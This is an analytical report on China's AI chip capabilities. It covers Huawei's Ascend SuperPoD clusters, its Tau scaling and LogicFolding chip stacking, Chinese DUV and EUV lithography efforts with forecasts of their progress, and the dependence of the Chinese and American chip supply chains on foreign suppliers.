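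Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and eight groups make up the full system. Huawei calls a SuperPoD "a single logical machine", but the speed of communication inside it depends on the distance between chips. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested.

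Huawei's bandwidth figure of about 1 TB per second in each direction therefore measures something different from Nvidia's. It is the rate at which a chip can put data into the network, and the data may reach a distant chip more slowly. *UB-Mesh* (2025), a paper on the network design, describes several routes of different lengths between two chips and proposes using the longer ones as well, to use more of the network's capacity. Huawei hasn't published the system's bisection bandwidth, which is the rate at which data can pass between two halves of the machine, so outsiders can't tell how much the network slows down when all the chips are busy.

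Mixture-of-experts models can still run well on the SuperPoD if the software keeps most of the traffic between nearby chips. Dividing a model by layers can also work well, because each group of chips only has to pass its results to the next. The system is much less suited to splitting each calculation among thousands of chips, which would have to exchange data constantly, so a developer would have to confine that method to a small part of the machine. Training a large model usually combines several of these methods and so depends heavily on software, where Huawei is weak.

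Large systems also break down more often. 陶 notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3.1, on about 16,000 chips, stopped 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a full SuperPoD would stop about four times a day. Mint reports that some data-centre operators warn the software and reliability problems will be difficult to solve.

The system is also less powerful than its chip count suggests. A full SuperPoD fills 160 cabinets and is supposed to reach 16 exaFLOPS (16,000 petaFLOPS) on 4-bit numbers, which between six and seven racks of Nvidia's Rubin chips would match. The version Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips and 2 exaFLOPS, about as much as two racks of Nvidia's B300s. Google also builds groups this large, connecting 9,216 of its TPUs at speeds that likewise depend on where the chips sit.

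For 2027, Huawei plans a system with 4,096 Ascend 960 chips. It should match the 8-bit speed of the 8,192-chip SuperPoD because each chip is twice as fast. Huawei will also move the optical parts closer to the chips. TechNode reports that 5,500 of the new optical units replace 40,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 130 watts per chip.

Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, argues that improvements of this kind are narrowing the effective gap with Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. They plausibly give customers more from a given number of Ascends, but they add little to China's total computing power, which also depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026, enough for only 39 full SuperPoDs.

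### Tau scaling and LogicFolding

Huawei presents its clusters and its stacked chips as parts of one idea, the Tau scaling law. He Tingbo, who heads its chip business, announced it at a conference in Shanghai in May 2026. Tau (τ) is the usual symbol for a time constant, which for a simple circuit measures how long a signal takes to get through:

τ = resistance × capacitance

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so halving the length cuts the delay to about a quarter. Huawei (2026) proposes "tau scaling", which measures progress by shorter delays rather than smaller transistors. These delays range from those inside a single transistor to those between the racks of a SuperPoD. Tau scaling is a design strategy rather than a law of nature. Huawei says it has applied the strategy in 381 chips over six years, so the term must cover a lot of ordinary engineering.

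The newest part of the strategy is LogicFolding, in which designers split a circuit between two dies and bond one on top of the other. Some signals can then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the die. Huawei says typical wiring inside a processor core becomes 20% shorter, and some of the slowest paths become 70% shorter. The dies need far more connections between them than the solder bumps in HBM allow, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly.

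The first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in Huawei's top phone in October 2026. The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice the chip open, and Bùi describes the findings in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. SMIC appears to make the upper die on its N+3 process and the lower one on the older N+2. Each large block of the chip spans both layers. In the fastest processor core, for example, most of the circuits that calculate are on top, with their fast memory directly below. About 80,000 vertical channels carry power and signals up from underneath, and the space around them takes up 8% of the lower die.

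### What the phone chip achieved

Huawei says folding raised the density of its phone chip by 54%, from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. If the two dies are the same size, the chip has 54% more transistors on twice as much silicon, so each transistor takes up about 30% more silicon than before. AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026) confirms that the method needs more wafers. Phone chips already compete with Ascend chips for wafers.

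Huawei's starting figure of 155 million on a single layer is also doubtful. SMIC's densest process reaches only 113 million, so Huawei must have counted differently. Analysts cited in Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026) warn that Huawei's density figures may be inflated. 24 Chasa's *„Хуауей“ представи серията смартфони Mate 90 с нови чипове Kirin* puts the increase over the previous chip at only 28%, which would mean a starting figure of 186 million.

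Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei Mate 90 Pro Max và chip Kirin 9050 Pro* reports that the phone ran a demanding game smoothly on about 4.2 watts, as efficiently as a recent iPhone. Folding has therefore given Huawei a better phone chip without EUV, though it still trails the best chips from Apple and Qualcomm in standard benchmarks.

### Heat, alignment and yield

Heat is harder to remove from a stack because heat from one layer has to pass through the other. Huawei responds to this concern with measurements from the phone chip, summarised in TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). At equal performance, the fastest processor core used 41% less power, and the NPU, the part that runs AI models, used 66% less.

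Most of the NPU's saving probably came from a lower voltage. Huawei reduced it from 0.85 to 0.55 volts, and the energy for each operation rises roughly with the square of the voltage:

(0.55 ÷ 0.85)² ≈ 0.42

The lower voltage alone would therefore cut power by about 58%. The NPU could run at that voltage because its clock speed was 63% lower, and it kept the same output by doing more work in each cycle. Folding helped by making room for more circuits, but in an Ascend, Huawei would want to use those circuits for extra speed. He Tingbo warns in her paper that power could rise if designers use all the time they save to run the chip faster. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip.

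Alignment also gets harder as dies grow. The phone chip has about 50 million vertical connections, spaced 1.5 micrometres apart. A 400-square-millimetre die with the same spacing would have almost 180 million. A slightly warped wafer or a stray particle can spoil some of them. Huawei plans to reduce the spacing to 0.72 micrometres within three years, which will require even more precise alignment. TrendForce lists warping, alignment and design software among the problems that will need work for another three to five years.

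Yield falls because both dies in a stack have to work. With Epoch AI's figures of 70% for a phone die and 12% for an 800-square-millimetre AI die, the share of stacks with two good dies is:

phone chip: 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 49%

full-size AI chip: 0.12 × 0.12 ≈ 1.4%

Bonding failures would reduce both numbers further. In this simple model, a stack is as likely to work as one flat die with the same total area. Two of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would form a working stack about 12% of the time, the same yield as the large die that Huawei avoided by splitting the 950 in two.

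Huawei could improve on this by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, although LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that join whole wafers, so each die is bonded to whichever one lies opposite, even if it is faulty. Huawei can also include spare circuits. Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post Moore semiconductor era* reports that the company claims very low failure rates from this. AI chips contain many identical units, so a few faulty ones need not ruin the whole chip. SMIC's manufacturing may also produce fewer defects by 2030.

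### Why Huawei might succeed

Packaging is one of the stronger parts of China's chip industry. For decades, foreign companies have sent chips to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for assembly. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its storage chips, though these run cooler than processors and tolerate more defects.

China can also buy most of the equipment for stacking chips. Epoch AI finds no export controls on the machines that align and bond wafers, or on the machines that inspect the result. Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that bond individual dies, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. Those machines may be for other products, so the rise is only weak evidence of progress on LogicFolding. American controls do cover some of the tools for making the vertical channels through a die, and these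 tools matter more as the number of layers grows.

Starting with phones gives Huawei time to learn. Phone dies are small and produce little heat, and Huawei sells enough phones to expose many faults in the process. So far it uses the folded chip only in its most expensive phones.

### 2030 against 2028

Huawei expects the density of its phone chips to rise slowly to 292 million transistors per square millimetre in 2030, then jump to 400 million in 2031, which it describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers at the 2025 density would hold at most 310 million, so the jump probably requires a third layer, denser circuits or both. Even if Huawei reaches the target, the transistors will still be 5 to 7 nm-class. Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power, cost more and have a lower yield than a flat chip made on a true 1.4 nm process.

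The first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, should arrive around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in its Feynman generation in 2028, using TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. Epoch AI estimates that two such layers would hold over 500 million transistors per square millimetre, almost four times as many as the flat Ascend chips of 2028. If the Ascend 990 only matches the density of the phone chip that Huawei plans for 2030, it will still be well short of Feynman. Nvidia's schedule could slip, but Feynman would still have the denser transistors if it arrived two years late, at about the same time as the Ascend 990.

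Stacking could help Huawei more by speeding up access to memory than by increasing transistor density. In today's AI chips, data enters and leaves the logic die at its edges. Doubling the width of a die quadruples its area but only doubles its perimeter, so its capacity for arithmetic grows faster than its supply of data. Huawei hopes to bond memory directly above or below the logic, so that data can pass through the whole surface. That would let each chip generate answers faster, but Huawei would still need suitable memory, which China is short of.

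Folding would also use a lot of wafers. At today's estimated yield of 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, bonding whole wafers would take almost six times as many wafers per good stack as per good flat die (2 ÷ 0.35), and each stack would have at most about twice as many transistors. Halving the number of defects would reduce the ratio of wafers to about three and a half. Folding therefore makes little sense if wafers are scarce, but more if memory remains the tighter limit, because Huawei could then get more arithmetic from each gigabyte.

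## Can China build its own chipmaking machines?

Chinese companies can build many of the machines in a chip factory, but not yet the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require. In 2026 a state-owned company in Shanghai began making immersion DUV machines, which seem to be about as good as the ones ASML was selling in 2009. China also has an EUV prototype that produces light, but as of the last report it had made no working chips. The most detailed forecast puts large-scale use of Chinese machines for 7 nm chips in the mid-2030s, and of Chinese EUV machines in the late 2030s.

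### How light prints a circuit

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip. A lens shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical. The factory washes away part of the photoresist and etches the remaining pattern into the material underneath, then starts again with the next layer.

How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture (NA) of the lens, which measures how wide a cone of light it can focus:

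smallest spacing between lines ≈ 2 × *k* × wavelength ÷ NA

The factor *k* depends on the rest of the process and is about 0.28 at best in production. A dry DUV machine has air between the lens and the wafer, which limits its NA to about 0.93. An immersion machine fills the gap with water and reaches 1.35. With 193 nm light, the formula gives a spacing of about 116 nm for the dry machine and 80 nm for the immersion machine. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so even with an NA of 0.33 the spacing falls to about 23 nm.

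| Type of machine | Wavelength | Process nodes | Chinese-made machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-line | 365 nm | 250 to 800 nm | On sale |
| Dry DUV (krypton fluoride laser) | 248 nm | 130 to 180 nm | In limited use |
| Dry DUV (argon fluoride laser) | 193 nm | 65 to 130 nm | Few sales |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 7 to 45 nm | About five planned for 2026 |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 3 to 16 nm | Prototype only |

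The wavelengths and nodes come from TrendForce (2025).

EUV is much harder to handle than DUV because almost everything absorbs it, including glass and air. ASML's EUV machines therefore work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. A laser makes the light by hitting 50,000 tiny droplets of tin every second, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light, so less than 3% would be left after ten mirrors. This is one reason the light source has to be powerful.

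### From 28 nm to 7 nm with the same machine

The wires in a 28 nm-class chip are about 90 nm apart, so an immersion machine can print them in one exposure. In a 7 nm-class chip they are about 40 nm apart, which is too close for one exposure. The factory can instead print every second wire, etch the pattern, coat the wafer again and print the missing wires in the gaps.

The second exposure has to line up with the first. If the wires and the gaps between them are each 20 nm wide, an error of 5 nm leaves a gap of 15 nm on one side of a wire and 25 nm on the other. Engineers call this error overlay, and ASML's best immersion machines keep it to 2.5 nm. SMIC's technique of multiplying printed lines with thin films avoids some of the problem, but SMIC still needs extra exposures to cut the lines to length, and those must line up too.

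Repeated exposure also takes time. ASML's best immersion machines can expose 330 wafers an hour, but if a layer needs three exposures, they can finish that layer on only 110 wafers an hour. A slow or inaccurate machine can therefore be acceptable for making 28 nm chips but nearly useless for 7 nm ones.

### The first Chinese immersion machines

The Information reported on 27 July 2026 that China had begun mass-producing its own deep-ultraviolet (DUV) chipmaking tools, but did not name the manufacturer (*China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*). Reuters identified it the next day as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story carried by The Straits Times (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). Aishengna was founded in August 2023 and has two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion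 yuan (about $1 billion). It has taken in engineers from SMEE, China's oldest lithography company, and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei.

Aishengna plans to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. Reuters expected deliveries during 2026, while DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the first five had arrived. Both say the machines still need testing.

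ASML installs roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Aishengna plans to make about 4% as many in 2026 and 15% as many, or about 20, in 2027. TrendForce reported that about 70% of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 went to China, which would be around 90 machines if 2024 was typical. Aishengna's planned 2027 output would replace less than a quarter of those, even if its machines worked equally well.

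China's lithography machines probably don't match ASML's. The Financial Times compared the Yuliangsheng machine that SMIC has been testing since September 2025, apparently a forerunner of Aishengna's, with ASML's NXT:1950i, which first shipped in 2009. Reuters' source said Aishengna's machine was still far from matching ASML's. Nobody outside the project has seen figures for its speed or overlay, so it is hard to judge how many good chips it would produce, even if it can reach 7 nm through repeated exposure as claimed. Analysts at JP Morgan noted that making a handful of machines is different from making ones that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

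Most of the machines' parts are Chinese, but some critical ones come from Japan, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026), and delays at local suppliers have held back production. The photoresist is also mostly foreign. China made less than 1% of what it needed for 193 nm light in 2025, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc chỉ tự sản xuất được 3% vật liệu quang khắc*.

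Even a mediocre immersion machine could be useful, though, because only some layers of a 7 nm chip have the finest wires. If SMIC used Chinese machines for the coarser layers, it could keep more of its ASML machines for the finer layers. Whether SMIC plans to do this is unknown.

### SMEE's dry machine

In November 2026 SMEE showed a model of a different lithography machine at a Shanghai trade fair. It is a dry design that uses 365 or 248 nm light, so it belongs two or three rows above immersion DUV in the table. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reports the company's claims that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers for leading Chinese chipmakers and are available over 92% of the time. SMEE also says more than 90% of the key components are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as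 SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

Ten million wafers is less than it sounds if SMEE counts a wafer again each time it passes through a machine. At an assumed 100 wafers an hour and 92% availability, one machine would handle about 800,000 passes a year, so a dozen machines could reach ten million in about a year.

Even so, regular use in factories would be an improvement. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". An equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that one SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year in a customer's factory. SMEE's latest claims suggest that Chinese toolmakers have become better at building reliable machines for older chips, but they don't cover Aishengna's immersion machine.

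### The Shenzhen prototype

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The prototype fills almost a whole factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced working chips at the time of the report. Tom's Hardware wrote in July 2026 that the machine had not yet exposed a wafer.

The team built the prototype partly from components of older ASML machines bought second-hand. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and try to copy them, and earn bonuses for successfully reassembling them. People in the project say former ASML employees have been essential. The optics are the main difficulty. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to a copy of the Reuters investigation on SemiWiki, an industry forum.

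Even if a Chinese machine produced a working chip, a commercial version would still be a long way off. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019.

### A 15-watt light source

The Chinese start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source in October 2026. The company says the source produces more than 15 watts and that 90% of its components are Chinese, and it expects to need another three to five years to bring the technology to market (Tom's Hardware, *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*). ASML introduced 250-watt sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019 and now delivers about 600 watts. All else being equal, a 15-watt source would take about 17 times as long to expose a wafer as a 250-watt source and 40 times as long as a 600-watt one.

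The real gap is probably wider. ASML measures power at the point where the light enters the rest of the optics, after a mirror has collected it. Langdao apparently measures it at the glowing tin, before any of those losses. The company's other figures fit this reading. The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's* gives a 1,000-watt laser and a conversion efficiency above 2%:

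1,000 W × 2% = 20 W

At that efficiency, even 250 watts at the tin would take a 12,500-watt laser. Langdao says its source has run for more than 100 hours. Outsiders can't check the claim, and Langdao did not switch the machine on at the fair.

Other Chinese groups report better results on individual measures. A team at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts using a different method, based on an electric discharge. Another team, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, has reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42%, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. Weaker sources have other uses, and Zhai Tianqi, who runs the start-up EUVIC Optics, says its prototype can already help inspect chips for defects and develop photoresists.

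Chinese developers have reasons to publicise such prototypes early. In Jo (2026), *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University says state-backed projects have to show results and publicity attracts funding. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University suspects China also wants to persuade Washington that the export controls are pointless. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* gives an earlier example, a Hangzhou machine that draws circuits with an electron beam. Local officials claimed it could draw lines 8 nm wide, but it draws them point by point, which is far too slow for mass production.

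### Machines for the other steps

China does much better outside lithography. Domestic equipment made up 35% of what Chinese chip factories bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware. The share was over 40% for etching machines, which carve the pattern into the wafer, and for deposition machines, which add thin films. It was 25% for machines that inspect and measure the results, and 18% for lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging. Bernstein Research puts the overall share lower, at 28% in 2026, but expects 52% in 2028, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. Naura is now the world's fifth-largest maker of chip equipment. But Nikkei Asia found that domestic machines had caused SMIC and CXMT to lose a significant number of chips to defects. American and allied firms still dominate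 chip-design software, though there is no comparable figure for China's share. In March 2026, the head of Empyrean, a Chinese supplier of this software, and other industry leaders called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak".

### Using ASML's history as a guide

The most detailed public forecast is AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate in June 2026. It predicts when Chinese-made immersion DUV machines will be used to make 7 nm chips, and Chinese-made EUV machines to make 5 nm chips, in large-scale commercial production rather than just to make a few working chips.

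The forecast assumes that China will take as long as ASML and its customers did. One estimate measures that time from when each industry began work on the technology, and the other measures it from the old ASML model comparable to China's best machine.

| Goal | Starting point abroad | Years to commercial use | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm, immersion DUV | First DUV research machine, 1988 | 30 | SMEE founded, 2002 | 2032 |
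| 7 nm, immersion DUV | ASML's first DUV machine, 1991 | 27 | SMEE's first 248 nm machine, 2011 | 2038 |
| 7 nm, immersion DUV | ASML's machines of 2007 | 8 to 11 | Yuliangsheng prototype, 2025 | 2033 to 2036 |
| 5 nm, EUV | American EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | *Made in China 2025*, 2015 | 2038 |
| 5 nm, EUV | American EUV consortium, 1997 | 23 | Huawei's serious involvement, 2021 | 2044 |
| 5 nm, EUV | ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008 | 12 to 14 | Shenzhen prototype, 2025 | 2037 to 2039 |

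Counting from the start of each industry is the weaker method, because the starting dates are rather arbitrary. China relaunched its lithography programme in 2008 after the first attempt failed. Counting from 2008 instead of from SMEE's founding would move the earliest date for immersion DUV from 2032 to 2038.

Matching machines is more informative but depends on judging the quality of the Chinese ones correctly. The low end of the 8-to-11-year range is the time ASML took to go from its 2007 machines to one capable of 7 nm, and the high end adds the three years before TSMC began making 7 nm chips commercially. SMIC already makes such chips on ASML machines, so it might need less time than TSMC once it had an equally good Chinese machine, which favours the earlier date, 2033. But ASML had been selling immersion machines for three years by 2007, while Yuliangsheng had only supplied a few for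 testing.

AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point and lists reasons to adjust them. China knows which approaches worked, so it can skip mistakes such as ASML's early attempt to make EUV light from xenon. It can also hire ASML's former staff, copy old machines, steal designs and use AI to write software and run simulations. China's main state chip fund has about $48 billion for its current phase, and lithography is one of its priorities.

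China also lacks much of what made ASML successful. ASML has 5,100 suppliers, and some that helped develop its EUV machines, such as Zeiss in optics and Trumpf in lasers, were already world leaders when that work began. TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in ASML and tested its machines for years. Chinese chipmakers have less experience, and they prefer ASML's machines whenever they can buy them. The government can change that preference more easily than it can give them experience, and since the end of 2025 it has required chipmakers adding capacity to buy at least half the equipment for it from Chinese companies.

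### What UBS and RAND found

The Swiss bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume production with immersion DUV within two to five years, or between 2028 and 2031. It studied patents for light sources and lasers and concluded that China was roughly where ASML had been in 2004. TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) relays the finding from Bloomberg and adds that China is unlikely to develop EUV machines "within the next decade", or before about 2036. UBS probably did mean a full decade, because TNW's summary also says that China will not have a viable EUV alternative within that time, although its headline, *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, covers only the years to 2030.

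UBS and AI Futures Project disagree less about immersion DUV than their dates suggest. ASML shipped the NXT:1950i five years after 2004, so UBS's estimate of two to five years would be reasonable for a machine suited to 28 nm chips. ASML took 11 years from 2004 to produce an immersion machine capable of 7 nm, and at that pace China would have one in 2037. It is unclear from the published summaries which kind of chip UBS had in mind. ASML needed 15 years from 2004 for EUV, and at that pace China would have it in 2041, which is within AI Futures Project's range.

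Patents are an incomplete measure of progress. A company can patent a good laser long before it can fit one into a working machine, and a secret state project may publish very little.

*How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, a study by the American research organisation RAND, compares how a panel of experts and a large group of online forecasters predicted whether China could produce advanced lithography machines by 2026 and by 2030. The two groups identified similar factors, and the experts were slightly more accurate, according to ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap* (2026). The study appeared in May 2026, so only the 2026 forecasts could have been checked for accuracy. Experts who correctly doubted a breakthrough within months may not be better than the online forecasters at judging what China can do by 2030.

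Some individual forecasts are more optimistic about China. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. Both his prediction and the later dates could be right, because ASML's EUV machines were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

### Did the July news refute the June forecast?

ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented Aishengna's machines as an embarrassment for AI Futures Project, which had published its forecast barely a month earlier. The headline misstates the forecast, whose dates for immersion DUV begin in 2032. More importantly, the forecast was about large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips, while the July reports were about a first batch of machines for testing.

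AI Futures Project also knew that production was coming. It cited reports that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's machine and that mass production might begin in 2027, and it expected the result to resemble the NXT:1950i. The July news therefore put China ahead of that schedule by a year at most. If Aishengna's 2026 machine is as good as ASML's of 2009, the same method gives:

2026 + 6 years (ASML's 7 nm-capable machine of 2015) = 2032

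2026 + 9 years (TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018) = 2035

So the news moves the range from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035. It also slightly weakens the argument that Chinese chipmakers won't use domestic machines, since three of the largest chipmakers are due to receive some.

A bigger revision would need evidence from factories. Tom's Hardware suggests watching whether Aishengna gets close to 20 machines in 2027 and whether a customer publishes speed and yield figures for wafers made on them. AI Futures Project would also take it seriously if SMIC installed many Chinese machines in its production lines. Until Chinese machines can handle the finest layers, SMIC can expand its 7 nm production only by getting more out of its ASML machines or importing others. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would block those imports.

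## How much does each country still depend on foreign suppliers?

Chinese companies probably sell more than half of the AI chips bought in China, but they make them with foreign machines and often with foreign memory. American companies design the world's leading AI chips but rely on Taiwan to manufacture them, on South Korea for most of their memory and on the Netherlands for lithography machines. The United States also needs minerals that come mainly from China. America's main chip suppliers are in friendly countries, while most of China's have to follow American export controls.

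### Three meanings of self-sufficiency

People who say that China is becoming self-sufficient in AI chips may mean that Chinese companies supply the home market, that they use Chinese tools, memory and materials, or that they make enough good chips for China to keep up with the best in the world. China's score depends heavily on which of these they mean:

| Meaning | Measure | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
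| Chinese companies supply the home market | Share of AI chips shipped in China, first half of the year | 47% to 66% |
| Chinese suppliers provide the inputs | Share of Huawei's AI chips with Chinese memory | about two-thirds |
| | Share with logic dies printed on Chinese lithography machines | practically none |
| Supply is enough to keep up with the best | Huawei's output of compute compared with Nvidia's | under 4% |

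In July 2026, the Chinese company Sugon opened a cluster of 100,000 AI processors that Global Times called fully domestic. The newspaper described the chips as Chinese-designed, but that does not establish where their silicon and memory came from.

### Who supplies the Chinese market

The research firm IDC counts the AI chips shipped in China. The 2025 figures below come from The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* and the 2026 figures from Baptista and Pan's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

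| Supplier | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 3% | 4% |
| All chips shipped | about 4 million | 2.008 million |

The Chinese companies that IDC named, including Hygon with 3%, held 47% of the market in the first half of 2026. Smaller Chinese firms and foreign ones such as AMD shared another 19%. If AMD kept the 4% it had in 2025, the Chinese total was about 62%, up from 41%.

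Nvidia's decline changed these shares more than Huawei's growth did. Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000, to 572,000.

IDC did not say which models Nvidia's 678,000 chips were or whether it had counted smuggled ones. According to a Tom's Hardware article that SoylentNews reposted in May, Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and none of the H200s it had a licence to sell there had shipped. If all 678,000 chips were H20s, they would provide about 115,000 H100e, roughly a third as much compute as Huawei's chips. But if a quarter were smuggled B200s, Nvidia's chips would provide more compute than Huawei's.

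Government pressure explains part of the shift. Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Regulators have also told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to two Reuters sources cited by Live Trading News. Much of China's AI infrastructure receives state money, so this rule could cover a large part of the market.

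DeepSeek, a private company, plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips, equal to half the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. They would cost about $6 billion at September's price. About 32,000 of Nvidia's B300s could do as much 8-bit arithmetic for $1.3 billion, but DeepSeek can't legally import them.

Chinese chipmakers' revenue is growing quickly as a result. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, took in 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in the first half of 2026, up 147%, and almost eliminated its losses, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was 1.55 billion yuan, nearly 19 times as much as a year earlier, and its competitor MetaX took in 1.5 billion yuan, up 367%. Both companies are still small compared with Huawei, which expects about $12 billion from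 AI chips in 2026.

Chip manufacturers' results are harder to interpret. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter, and Global Times reported that 90.8% of it came from China. CXMT's revenue rose sevenfold to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), but most of that came from selling ordinary memory during a worldwide shortage, so it is weak evidence that CXMT can supply AI chips.

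Banks expect the Chinese share to keep rising. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese companies will have 86% of a $67 billion home market by 2030, up from less than half in 2025, according to Mint. The Straits Times gives the bank's estimate of the 2030 market as 646 billion yuan, or about $96 billion, so the market's size is less certain than the Chinese share. UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors as early as 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Both forecasts probably assume that Washington and Beijing will keep blocking most of Nvidia's chips from China.

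### Why a large share can mean few chips

Market share measures who sold the chips, not whether buyers got as many as they wanted:

domestic share = domestic chips ÷ (domestic chips + foreign chips)

The Chinese share of chips sold in China would rise to 100% if foreign chips disappeared, even if Chinese factories made no more chips than before. If Nvidia had sold no chips in China in the first half of 2026 and everything else had stayed the same, the Chinese share would have risen from about 62% to 94%, but the country would have had a third fewer chips.

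A Chinese research group cited by Global Times estimates that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 but accounted for 20% to 30% of global demand. Even if Chinese companies had sold all their chips at home, they would have met only between a fifth and a third of China's demand.

UBS's forecast of nearly 90% for 2028 is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, will produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia that year, because Chinese companies could dominate a market that is still very short of chips.

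### What is foreign in an Ascend chip

Huawei has replaced its foreign suppliers one component at a time:

| Chip | Logic dies | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | Mostly TSMC | Samsung and SK Hynix |
| Ascend 950PR | SMIC | Probably CXMT |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC | About three-quarters Chinese, one-quarter smuggled |

The memory figures for the 950 chips come from Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 output. In that breakdown, 430,000 910Cs and 80,000 950DTs use foreign HBM, which is about a third of all the chips. They provide a larger share of the compute, because the 910C is faster than the 950 on Epoch AI's measure:

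(430,000 × 0.76 + 80,000 × 0.51) ÷ 870,000 ≈ 42%

That share should fall quickly once the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. Fang Xingdong, a Zhejiang University professor who wrote a book about Ascend, sees the 950 as the start of a shift to an entirely Chinese supply chain, according to HK01's *台積電斷供逼華為另闢戰線 昇騰950突圍*.

China has barely begun to replace foreign lithography machines. SMIC prints its most advanced dies on ASML's machines, and the first Chinese immersion machines are still in testing. China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Its factories also buy many other foreign tools. Suppliers sold $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment to China in 2025, 36% of the world total, according to industry data in Exame's *IAs chinesas colam nas líderes* (2026). If the $49.3 billion includes sales by Chinese toolmakers,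 and their share was 35%, as industry figures suggest, about $32 billion of the equipment came from abroad.

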